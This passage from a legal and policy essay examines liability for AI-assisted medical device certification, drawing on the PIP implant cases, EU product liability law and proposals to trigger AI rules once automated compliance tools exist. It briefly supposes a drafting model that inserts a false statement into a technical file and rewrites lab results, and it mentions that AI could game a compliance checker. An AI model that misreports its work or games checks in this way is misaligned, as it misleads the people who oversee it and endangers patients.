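None of this helps a patient if the manufacturer cannot pay. The leading European cases on certifiers arose for that reason. They involved no AI, but they show what courts expect from a certifier whose client has given it false documentation.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. Its technical file listed an approved silicone gel from NuSil, but PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body separate from TÜV SÜD, assessed PIP's quality system and design file from 1997 to 2010. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, according to the German court that referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It announced every visit in advance and never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

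PIP used the warning it got before each visit to switch production to the approved gel and hide all traces of the industrial one, as Germany's highest civil court later recounted. The implants had been rupturing unusually often, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected PIP and discovered the fraud. TÜV Rheinland then suspended PIP's certificates.

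A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. More than 16,000 women had their implants removed by July 2015, although health officials in several countries said the implants were not toxic and probably did not raise the risk of breast cancer (AFP's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)).

PIP went bankrupt, and its insurance policy with Allianz covered only damage in France and its overseas territories. Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* that the EU Court of Justice found in 2020 that this limit was not indirect discrimination by nationality. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a French appeal court ordered Allianz to compensate 29 patients but rejected the claims of two women whose operations took place in Italy and Canada. The reinsurer Gen Re put the number of potential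 claimants worldwide at more than 400,000. It thought claimants were suing the notified body probably because PIP had too little cover.

### What a notified body must examine

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body.

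The EU court answered in Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). Its reasoning has four steps:

1. The device directive of the time imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records.
2. It did give notified bodies the power to do all of these things, and some discretion over when to use it.
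3. That discretion has limits. If there are signs that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can stand.
4. The procedure exists to protect patients, but national law decides whether a patient can claim compensation from a negligent notified body.

TÜV Rheinland and the patients could both find support in this. A notified body may rely on announced visits and the manufacturer's documents unless it sees something suspicious, in which case it must act. The later cases therefore depended on what TÜV Rheinland had seen and what it should have concluded from it.

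The current Medical Devices Regulation is stricter than the rules it replaced, because it requires unannounced audits and sample tests even when nothing suggests that a device is non-compliant. A notified body that skipped them today would find it much harder to argue that it had been careful.

### A decade of French judgments

French courts changed their minds several times about TÜV Rheinland:

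| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Annulled the 2015 judgment |
| January 2021 | Appeal court, Versailles | In TÜV Rheinland's favour |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable from September 2006 to April 2010 |
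| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the finding of liability and reopened its starting date |

After the Toulon judgment, TÜV Rheinland had to pay 1,700 women an advance of €3,400 each, about €5.8 million in total. When it won on appeal in 2015, the women were supposed to repay the money, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, applied the Schmitt ruling in 2018. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the court thought TÜV Rheinland should have investigated further. TÜV Rheinland's subcontractor had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials, and further investigation might have shown that PIP had bought far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold.

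The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence called this discrepancy obvious and said it had lasted for years. It upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability, admitted the claims of 13,456 people and rejected those of 6,205. The Cour de cassation had sent the 2015 case back to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which also held TÜV Rheinland liable.

TÜV Rheinland appealed, arguing that nobody could see the shortage of gel by glancing at order forms. An auditor would have had to separate this gel from seven others that PIP bought from the same supplier, count only the implants that used it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Complaints would not have revealed the fraud either, it said, because the rupture rate was about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009.

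The Cour de cassation (2023) disagreed, finding that the clues available to the auditors together justified an unannounced visit. The auditors had checked the order forms, and PIP had bought too little of the approved gel since 2002 and none in 2004. They had also found repeated faults in sterilisation and complaint handling. An unannounced visit would have revealed the barrels of industrial gel because PIP would have had no time to hide them.

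The Paris judges had held TÜV Rheinland liable only from September 2006. The Cour de cassation annulled that limit for one distributor because the missing gel had been a clue before then. In a companion judgment, it rejected a start date of April 2001 because the fraud had begun only at the end of 2002. The certifier is therefore liable only for harm it would have prevented by reacting to the clues in time.

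The court also upheld the liability of the subcontractor, TÜV Rheinland France. Its auditors had played down the faults they found and recommended keeping the certificate. The company had grown too close to PIP and handled fee-setting for the notified body.

Patients outside the EU could also claim, because people there trust the CE marking. The Paris court had awarded provisional sums of €3,000 for the violation of patients' right to respect for their health and €3,000 for anxiety. The Cour de cassation agreed that each woman did not need medical proof of her own anxiety.

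Two rulings in 2024 again accepted that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of PIP's fraud, a finding that became final in 2018. That is true, but it does not contradict the civil judgments, because a certifier can be a victim of fraud and still have been careless.

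### The German judgments

In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Mrs Schmitt's appeal because the lower court's binding findings showed no breach of duty.

The legal answer was clearer in a second case. A German health insurer had paid for operations to replace PIP implants in 26 women and claimed €50,287.15 from TÜV Rheinland. In its 2020 judgment, *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen*, the Bundesgerichtshof rejected one legal basis for the claim and accepted another.

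The insurer first argued that the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland also protected patients. German law sometimes allows this, such as when someone commissions an expert report to show to a third party. The court rejected this argument because PIP had signed the contract to gain market access, and the women had not chosen their implants because of TÜV Rheinland's work. It added that the CE marking is a legal condition for sale, not a special seal of quality. The French court took a very different view of the confidence the marking inspires.

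But the court held that patients could sue for negligence, because the rules on notified bodies exist to protect them. It gave two reasons that would apply equally to a notified body that uses AI. First, a state authority that negligently approved a medicine could be liable, so a private body doing similar work should be too. Second, if only the manufacturer could sue, a notified body could be sued for being too strict but not for being too lenient.

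The court sent the question of whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent back to the appeal court in Nuremberg. A patient can now sue a notified body for negligence in both France and Germany. She has to prove the negligence, whereas the manufacturer is liable even if it was not negligent.

### What this means for the pump

Whether the notified body is liable for the pump depends on what was in the file. Suppose the laboratory's report gives the old tubing's part number and the design drawing gives the new tubing's. The notified body then held a clue, just as TÜV Rheinland held PIP's order forms. If the model also rewrote the laboratory's results to use the new number throughout, nothing in the file would look wrong, and the patient would have to show that the assessor should have asked for the laboratory's original report.

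Software may raise the standard of care. TÜV Rheinland could argue that comparing gel purchases with implant sales was laborious. A document tool can compare every part number in a file in seconds, so a notified body that has one would struggle to argue that the comparison was too much work. Once most notified bodies have such a tool, one without it may have to explain why.

The tool's records could decide the case. If it flagged the two part numbers and the assessor dismissed the warning without giving a reason, the patient has strong evidence of negligence. A tool that raises hundreds of trivial warnings is a legal risk as well as a nuisance, because one of them may later prove to have been important. The notified body should record why it dismissed each serious warning, and it should not delete the records to avoid this risk.

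The patient must also prove that the error caused the injury. If the assessor had asked about the tubing, the manufacturer would have had to run a new test, and the pump would probably not have gone on sale in that form. If the notified body got its first clue in a later audit, patients injured before then could not base a claim on it.

### The supplier of the checking tool

Two suppliers could be involved, one whose model wrote the false sentence and one whose checking tool failed to detect it. The first question is whether the checking tool could be a defective product under the new directive even though it ran on the notified body's computers and never touched the patient.

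Software counts as a product whether a supplier sells it on a disk or runs it as an online service. The checking tool is not a component of the pump, because nobody built it into the pump or connected the two, so the patient would have to treat the tool as a product in its own right. The pump's dosing software is a component, and its maker could be liable alongside the pump's manufacturer.

The tool's maker could be liable even if the tool harmed nobody directly, because the directive requires that a defect caused the harm but does not require physical contact. For example, a family injured in a fire could claim against the maker of a smoke alarm that stayed silent.

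The supplier has better arguments. The preamble to the directive excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, and the EU court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A false pass is also wrong information. The patient could reply that she is complaining about the program that produced the information, which a newspaper reader cannot do.

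She would also have to show that the tool was defective, and one mistake is weak evidence of a defect. If the supplier said the tool misses 10% of violations, and it does, the tool performed as the notified body could expect. Her case would be stronger if the tool had failed on every file with a change of tubing, or if the supplier had concealed the tool's real miss rate.

Finally, the supplier would argue that the assessor made the decision. This is probably its best defence if it told users to read the original documents, but a weaker one if it advertised the tool as a replacement for reading them. On balance, a court would probably accept that the tool is a product but hesitate to find that the tool caused the injury. No court can have decided the point yet, because the directive does not apply before 9 December 2026.

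The same analysis applies to the model that drafted the file, except that the manufacturer had a chance to read the draft before signing the declaration of conformity. US courts took a similar view of taxpayers who failed to read their returns.

The directive compensates people for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover a company's financial losses, so if the tool wrongly flags a good pump and delays its launch by a year, the manufacturer has to rely on its contracts.

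### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

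The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the pump case. The proposal's preamble excluded cases where an AI system only advises and a person then makes the decision, because the harm can be traced to that person. A tool that assists an assessor fits this description. That reasoning holds only if the person really does decide, which automation bias puts in doubt.

A patient who sues the supplier for negligence must rely on ordinary national law. She would need to find out how the supplier tested the tool, whether it knew about the fault, and whether the notified body would have acted on a correct warning. Most individuals could not afford the experts needed for such a case.

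### Negligent misstatement and the Air Canada chatbot

In common-law countries such as England and Canada, someone who suffers a loss after relying on a careless statement can sometimes sue for negligent misstatement. The claimant normally has to show that:

- the speaker owed her a duty of care, usually because of a special relationship between them
- the statement was false or misleading
- the speaker made it carelessly
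- she reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result

The modern English rule comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy, and the bank gave a favourable answer "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost its money. The House of Lords accepted that a careless reference could create liability, but the bank won because of its disclaimer. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the same court refused to make a company's auditors liable to investors who bought shares relying on the audited accounts, because auditors could otherwise owe unlimited sums to people they had never heard of.

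In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied these rules to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow applications after travel, and it refused his claim.

Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also noted that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

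The decision supports Vollebregt's view that a company cannot blame its software. It is a weak precedent, because the tribunal handles minor disputes and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt also had an easier case than the patient does, since he was the airline's customer, asked it a direct question, and spent money because of the answer. The closest equivalent would be a hospital that asks a notified body's chatbot whether the pump's certificate covers the new tubing, is wrongly told that it does, and buys 200 pumps.

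The patient probably never saw the certificate, so she would struggle to show that she relied on it. A visible seal sometimes solves this problem. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, and a California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher.

Someone with a physical injury may not need to prove reliance. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, allegedly with a propeller that did not match its gearbox. It crashed and injured a passenger. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care, whether or not the passenger knew about the certificate. The case is a good parallel for a pump with the wrong tubing.

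English courts have treated lost property differently from physical injury. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed the cargo owners no duty of care, partly because shipping contracts and insurance already divided such losses. An English court would therefore probably be more receptive to a claim by the injured patient than to one by a hospital that had wasted money on the pumps.

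### The regulator

In Europe the patient might also sue the state for supervising the notified body badly, but this is difficult. In Schmitt, the EU court repeated an earlier ruling that a duty to supervise does not by itself give injured people a right to compensation, even if the law aims to protect them. National law may go further. In Germany, according to the Bundesgerichtshof, a state authority can be liable for breach of duty, at least when no other source of compensation is available.

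French law allows people to sue the state for anxiety. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists three conditions: a fault by the administration, a resulting high risk of serious illness, and the victim's awareness of that risk. These come from litigation over chlordecone, an insecticide that banana growers used in Guadeloupe and Martinique from 1972 to 1993. A finding that the state is liable may still bring victims little money. *Le chlordécone, un scandale sanitaire aux maigres réponses judiciaires* (2026), in the French legal newspaper JSS, describes the state as responsible but the courts' response to victims as inadequate.

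Regulators also depend on documents. The French regulator suspended sales of PIP's implants in December 2000 because documents were missing, and lifted the suspension within months after PIP supplied them. The fraud had not yet begun, but a later review of the same kind would have relied on false documents.

In the United States, a patient generally cannot sue the federal government over decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement, but she can sue if an official broke a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and the Supreme Court allowed a claim that the government had licensed the vaccine without required test data. If an FDA reviewer used Elsa and judged the dosing evidence wrongly, the patient would probably lose. If the reviewer skipped a compulsory step because Elsa's output listed the data as present, she might have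 a case.

American approval can also protect the manufacturer from patients' claims, but a European certificate does not. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a catheter that burst inside a patient, the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval barred most state-law claims about the device's design and labelling. The ruling does not protect a manufacturer that departed from what the FDA approved, so selling the pump with unapproved tubing could still lead to a claim. But if the FDA had approved the new tubing because of the false sentence, the error might make it harder for the patient to get compensation.

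### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree by contract which of them bears a loss, but they cannot use that contract against a patient who did not sign it. The Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people. English law forbids a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

Suppose the patient's care will cost €2 million and the manufacturer pays her that amount. The manufacturer then claims against the supplier of the model that wrote the false sentence, but their contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, €20,000. The manufacturer can recover at most 1% of its loss, and only if it can show that the supplier broke the contract. The supplier may well have promised nothing about accuracy. A manufacturer or notified body should check the liability limit before relying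 on a tool, because a low limit leaves the buyer with nearly all the risk of the tool's errors.

A higher liability limit is worth paying for only if the supplier can meet it. A small start-up that promises €2 million may not have the money, so the customer should ask for proof of insurance.

The old medical device directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state covered them. In Schmitt, the EU court held that this requirement did not by itself give patients a right to compensation. Patients therefore still need another legal basis for a claim, though the insurance makes it more likely that a successful claim will be paid.

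The PIP litigation shows how large a certifier's exposure can be. If all 13,456 claimants in Aix-en-Provence received the €6,000 that the Paris court provisionally awarded some women for moral harm and anxiety, the total would be about €81 million, excluding any compensation for operations. If several notified bodies used the same AI tool, a flaw in it could affect many manufacturers at once, and those bodies might all claim on their insurance in the same year. An insurer that treated each body's mistakes as unrelated when setting premiums would charge too little and might be unable to pay the claims.

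Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance policies cover software, psychological injury and lost data. Companies should also check for territorial limits, because some PIP patients lost their claims against Allianz as a result of such limits.

### Should the party best placed to prevent the error pay?

Many lawyers and economists argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, an idea the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Someone who has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, but holding them liable is wasteful if another party could prevent the same accident for less.

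Suppose there is a 1% chance that the file names the wrong tubing, and the resulting injury would cost €1 million. The expected loss is €10,000. The manufacturer can check the tubing for €500 by asking the engineer who ordered it, which would catch 90% of such errors. The notified body would have to spend €5,000 to get the original laboratory records. Either check is worth making on its own. But once the manufacturer has checked, the expected loss falls to €1,000, so the notified body's check would cost more than it saves.

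On this reasoning, different parties should pay for different errors:

| Error | Who can prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The file names the wrong tubing | The manufacturer, which knows what it bought |
| Two documents in the file disagree and nobody asks why | The notified body, which has both in front of it |
| The tool misreads the same clause for every pump | The supplier, which can test and correct it once |
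| Several notified bodies miss the same kind of fault | The regulator, which can compare their results |

The PIP case exposes a weakness in the argument. The manufacturer could have prevented the harm at no cost by not cheating, but it cheated and then had no money to pay. A check by the notified body costs more, but it is worth making because some manufacturers cheat. The Bundesgerichtshof thought that a manufacturer's insolvency alone did not justify a claim against others, but it accepted that certifiers need their own reason to be careful.

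The approach is also hard to apply after an accident. Errors look easy to prevent in hindsight, and the patient cannot know whether the fault began with an engineer, a model or an assessor. If she had to identify the cheapest avoider before anyone paid her, she might wait as long as the PIP patients. She should be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving fault, and the companies can divide the cost afterwards. The new directive largely works this way, although the supplier's contract may prevent the manufacturer from passing on the cost of an error that only the supplier could have corrected.

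The French judgments require a certifier to follow up the clues it has, but not to conduct a perfect review. A notified body can meet that standard by investigating serious discrepancies and recording its reasons, which is cheaper than testing every pump. This weakens an objection that notified bodies might raise, that more liability would make them excessively cautious. The concern is still real, because they could order unnecessary tests, raise their fees or refuse unusual devices, and patients would then wait longer for useful products.

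Under this arrangement, the supplier is the hardest party to hold liable. It knows its tool's error rates better than any customer does, and one correction can protect every later file. But its contract may limit its liability, and the patient may be unable to prove that the tool caused her injury. Notified bodies could press for higher liability limits and for access to test results, especially if they negotiate together. Legal protection for users of approved tools would make the problem worse if it removed their reason to press for either.

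## Whether the law should give weight to an automated finding

Protecting the users of approved tools is one of several ways a law could give weight to an automated pass. Suppose a regulator has approved a checking tool, the tool has passed the insulin pump, and an authority later claims that the alarm is too quiet. The table shows how much the pass could help the manufacturer.

| Legal effect of the pass | What happens in a dispute about the alarm |
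|---|---|
| None | The court examines the alarm as if nobody had run the tool |
| Evidence of care | The manufacturer can point to the pass, and the court decides how much it is worth |
| Rebuttable presumption of compliance | The court treats the alarm as compliant unless someone proves that it is not |
| Full substitute for assessment | The pass replaces the notified body's review and settles whether the pump met the rules |

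Evidence of care is about the manufacturer's conduct, while a presumption of compliance is about the pump. A manufacturer can take every reasonable step and still sell a pump that breaks the rules. In that case, the pass would help the manufacturer against a claim of negligence but not against an order to fix the alarm.

A presumption of compliance matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. The manufacturer normally has to show that its product complies, so it would lose such a case without the presumption and win with it. Products that meet harmonised standards already get this presumption. However, anyone can check a pump against the text of a standard, whereas outsiders cannot retrace how an automated tool reached its finding if the supplier keeps the tool's workings secret.

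### The argument for waiting until a tool exists

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that some AI regulation should take effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Cullen O'Keefe is research director at the Institute for Law & AI, and Kevin Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. They generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Their argument has four steps:

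1. People do much of the work of complying with rules on computers.
2. AI agents will be able to do many of these tasks, possibly faster, more reliably and more cheaply than people.
3. A regulator can verify that a particular tool does such a task well enough and at an acceptable price.
4. Some rules for AI can therefore wait until such a tool exists.

The proposal would mainly help small companies. When Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed the paper on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier estimated that updating a privacy policy can cost $5,000 in legal fees for a start-up that usually spends about $55,000 a month. Several AI laws spare small companies by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but this doesn't limit how much the companies still covered must pay. A rule that takes effect only once a cheap compliance tool exists would cap the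 cost for everyone.

Whether a legislature should wait for a cheaper automated tool depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose 100 companies would each spend $1 million a year on tests by human experts, and the tests would reliably prevent a $10 billion disaster. The tests cost $100 million a year in total, so they are worth requiring if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1%. If a tool cuts the price to $10,000 per company, the total falls to $1 million and the threshold falls to 0.01%. A legislature could reasonably wait for the tool if the risk is between these two thresholds, but waiting costs more than it saves if the risk is above 1%.

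### Which costs would fall

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some work will stay expensive. An AI agent can write a transparency report or track changes in the law, but it cannot guard a data centre. A rule may also require human testers, or a six-month wait before a company releases a model. The insulin pump would still need its laboratory tests and clinical evidence, so the argument suits AI regulation better than medical device regulation.

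The law professor Paul Ohm goes much further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), predicting that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers can treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. He finds that AI could automate every supposedly burdensome duty in the EU AI Act "partially or entirely". That phrase covers a wide range of savings, and he matches the duties with the general abilities of language models without measuring how often a model performs one incorrectly. The system that Roman and colleagues tested on one company's documents cut manual review by about 60%, a large saving but far from all of the cost.

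Ohm's conclusion also depends on his definition of compliance costs, which includes paperwork, legal interpretation and assessment but leaves out the changes that a rule requires in a product or a business. If a checker finds that the pump's alarm is too quiet, the manufacturer needs a new loudspeaker, a new casing and new tests. If the paperwork costs €200,000 and the redesign €1 million, automating 90% of the paperwork would reduce the total from €1.2 million to €1.02 million, a saving of 15%.

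Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed O'Keefe and Frazier, said that large technology companies can easily afford the paperwork and may object to what a rule makes them do. O'Keefe replied that cheap compliance would at least let people argue about whether the rule is worth having. Ohm says much the same and warns that legislators might respond to cheap compliance by writing rules too complex for people to understand.

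He also answers sceptics who think language models make too many mistakes for this work. He argues that if AI cannot manage simple compliance tasks, its errors are a strong reason to regulate it. That may be so, but companies would then bear the full cost of the rules, which is the problem he set out to solve in his essay.

A capable tool can also add to a company's duties. Ohm describes a case in Hamburg about LAION, an organisation that compiled a list of billions of images on the web. German copyright law lets owners forbid some automated copying, but only in a "machine readable" form. The trial court reasoned that ordinary written terms of use could count as machine readable because language models can now understand them. LAION won on another ground, but the court's reasoning shows how a court might come to expect companies to use AI for compliance.

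### Systems that change faster than people can check

Marino and Lane argue that AI regulation will need automated compliance, and not only to save money. They cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, but they say even a company with unlimited money could not keep up by hand. A modern AI system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers may change it continually, so a human assessment can be out of date by the time the assessor finishes it.

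The proposed solution is a loop between two programs. An "Inspector" checks the AI system against the law and reports any violation to a "Mechanic", which tries to repair it, for example by removing faulty training data or retraining a model. The loop repeats until the Inspector finds no violation. If the two programs get stuck, the software around them could pause the AI system.

The need for fast checks does not show that fast checks would be accurate. Marino and Lane propose to measure accuracy on a collection of complete AI systems that experts have labelled as compliant or not. But if these systems are too complex for people to assess, the experts seem unlikely to label them correctly. The best reply is probably that experts could spend months on a few systems, or plant known faults in them, and the program could then apply the same checks to thousands of others.

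How quickly AI systems change is also partly a choice. The maker of the insulin pump must ask its notified body before making a substantial change, and a law could similarly require AI developers to hold back a new version until someone has assessed it. This would delay improvements, including security fixes, so the case for continuous checking is strongest for changes that cannot safely wait.

### A draft automatability trigger

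O'Keefe and Frazier's central proposal is an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a regulation into force only once AI can perform the compliance work cheaply and reliably. They illustrate it with an invented law that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain AI models without authorisation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

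The law would cover a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing power and it made engineering a pathogen much easier for someone without advanced training in synthetic biology. "Much easier" means a 50% higher chance of success, or a 50% lower cost, than with the internet alone. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool met these conditions:

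- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
- Its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each no higher than 1%.
- Every company subject to the law can use it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a clear summary that a person can review.

All the numbers are placeholders. Such companies could easily afford the $10,000 price limit, which is a thousandth of what they would have spent on computing power. The error limits are harder to defend, because even a tool that met them could be wrong about half the models it flagged if the law covered only one model in a hundred.

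Showing that a tool met these requirements would also be very difficult. The Secretary would need to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and building such a collection would create the danger that the law is meant to prevent. Researchers also cannot establish whether a single model is dangerous by letting volunteers try to make a pathogen. They can use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, but their answer is then also an estimate.

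The proposal works better for rules where people can check compliance, such as a requirement to publish a report with certain contents. A regulator could assemble 300 incomplete reports in a few weeks. But these rules, for which the trigger is easiest to operate, do less to prevent a disaster.

The sample clause also does not provide for a tool that stops meeting the conditions. If the supplier raised the price to $100,000, or the tool did not work on a new type of model, the law would remain in force without the cheap tool that justified it. A legislature could require regular retests and specify in advance what happens if the tool fails. O'Keefe and Frazier also mention the risk that a malicious developer could use the tool's verdicts to train a model to be as dangerous as possible.

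### If the harm arrives before the tool

O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a trigger could bring a law into force too late, because a dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that detects it. They therefore leave the choice to legislators, who must decide whether regulating too early or too late would be worse.

Most of the public objections to the proposal come from Rozenshtein, a sympathetic critic who also works with O'Keefe's institute. He pointed out that regulators have often set future emissions limits for cars before the necessary technology existed, leaving manufacturers to develop it by the deadline. An automatability trigger removes the pressure of a deadline, because the law does not take effect until someone builds the tool.

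O'Keefe answered that legislatures usually do nothing, and that a binding promise to regulate later is better than a vague intention to return to the subject. Frazier suggested a fallback date, such as 18 months or three years, after which the law would apply with or without a tool. This solves most of the problem, because a good tool could still bring the law into force early but the lack of one could not delay it indefinitely.

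A fallback date also helps settle who would build the tool. AI companies have little reason to create something that will subject them to regulation. O'Keefe thinks outside firms would build it on existing models, including ones with freely available weights, and that antitrust law would stop AI companies from agreeing to withhold it. Frazier expects governments to pay for it. Still, a supplier would have to invest before it had guaranteed customers, and a fixed date would give it a better idea of when to expect them.

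The EU considered a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the European Commission proposed to start the rules 6 months after it had confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. The proposal included final dates in case the confirmation never came. Unlike the automatability trigger, it depended on general support for companies rather than on software that could do the work. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament rejected the condition and chose fixed dates. Companies can plan for a fixed date without having to guess when an official will make a decision.

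### Protection for companies that use approved tools

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator that can identify a good tool could also reward companies for using it. The regulator might inspect those companies less often, or the law might presume in enforcement cases that they complied while using the tool. A statute could even treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence claims.

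They would deny this protection to a company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it. This condition is hard to apply to honest mistakes. Suppose the pump's manufacturer had not noticed the model's false sentence about the new tubing. If that mistake cancels the protection, the manufacturer cannot rely on it, but if the protection survives, the manufacturer has less reason to read its own file.

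Rozenshtein raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Companies might adjust their models to satisfy the tool without making them safer. Frazier replied that they would have no incentive to do this, because the proposal does not reward them for the result. This is a fair answer for a tool that only collects and files information, but if a finding brought legal protection, companies would have that incentive. O'Keefe accepted that the problem is widespread and that AI could find ways around a measure more aggressively than people do.

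Protected companies may also stop looking for faults that the tool has missed. Suppose an engineer thinks the pump's alarm has a 5% chance of failing in cold weather. A test would cost €20,000, and the injuries from a faulty alarm would cost €2 million. The expected harm is €100,000, so the test is worth doing. But if passing the tool's check protects the manufacturer from every claim, it saves €20,000 by not testing, and the patients bear the risk.

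The law would have to withdraw protection both from companies that knew about a fault and from companies that ignored signs of one, such as the engineer's doubts. Otherwise, the manufacturer could keep its protection by avoiding the test.

A few suppliers might also dominate the market. O'Keefe and Frazier worry mainly that they could charge high prices, and suggest offering protection only if several approved tools are available. Competition lowers prices, but customers may choose the tool that passes the most files, just as manufacturers may avoid a strict notified body. Several tools may also run on the same language model and repeat its mistakes. A regulator would need to learn which model each tool uses, test all the tools on hidden files, and publish their miss rates.

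### Sales tax software that states have approved

Some American states already give legal protection to users of approved compliance software. Under their joint sales tax scheme, a shop can hand its tax work to a certified provider, whose software determines which products are taxable, applies the rate and keeps the records. The states have certified the software's accuracy and offer relief from liability for some errors, according to the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Certified Service Providers*. A shop can also file its own returns using certified software.

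State laws divide the cost of mistakes:

| Reason for the unpaid tax | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The state approved software that classified a type of product wrongly | The state |
| The certified software malfunctioned | The supplier |
| The shop committed fraud or made a material misrepresentation | The shop |

Washington law requires the tax department to review how tax software classifies the state's exemptions before accepting those classifications. If the department accepts a wrong one, users who rely on that acceptance owe no tax, interest or penalties for the mistake. Michigan's *MCL 205.825* gives similar relief. A West Virginia statute makes suppliers of certified software liable for underpayments caused by the software's errors. It also protects a shop from audits of sales processed by a certified provider, unless there is probable cause to suspect fraud or a material misrepresentation.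 The states may still check that the system works properly.

This software also played a small part in a major constitutional case, *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc.* (2018). The U.S. Supreme Court dropped its rule that a state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. The Court praised South Dakota for offering free software that protected sellers from audit liability, but it did not require other states to do the same, JD Supra reports. The argument resembles O'Keefe and Frazier's, since cheap software made a new duty easier to justify.

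Product regulators could copy the division of responsibility used in tax for rules that a program can apply exactly. But a state that forgives unpaid tax gives up only its own money. If a regulator approved a tool that misread the rule on pump alarms, it could fairly give up its right to fine the manufacturers that relied on it, but not an injured patient's claim, because she would then bear the loss from the regulator's mistake. Protection from fines is therefore much easier to justify than protection from claims by injured people, unless the state or the supplier compensates them.

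### Passes based on a borrowed identity

E-Verify, an American system that checks whether new employees may legally work, shows how a protected finding can go wrong. An employer enters a worker's details, and the system compares them with government records. A confirmation creates a rebuttable presumption that the employer did not knowingly hire an unauthorised worker, and the law protects employers who rely on the system in good faith.

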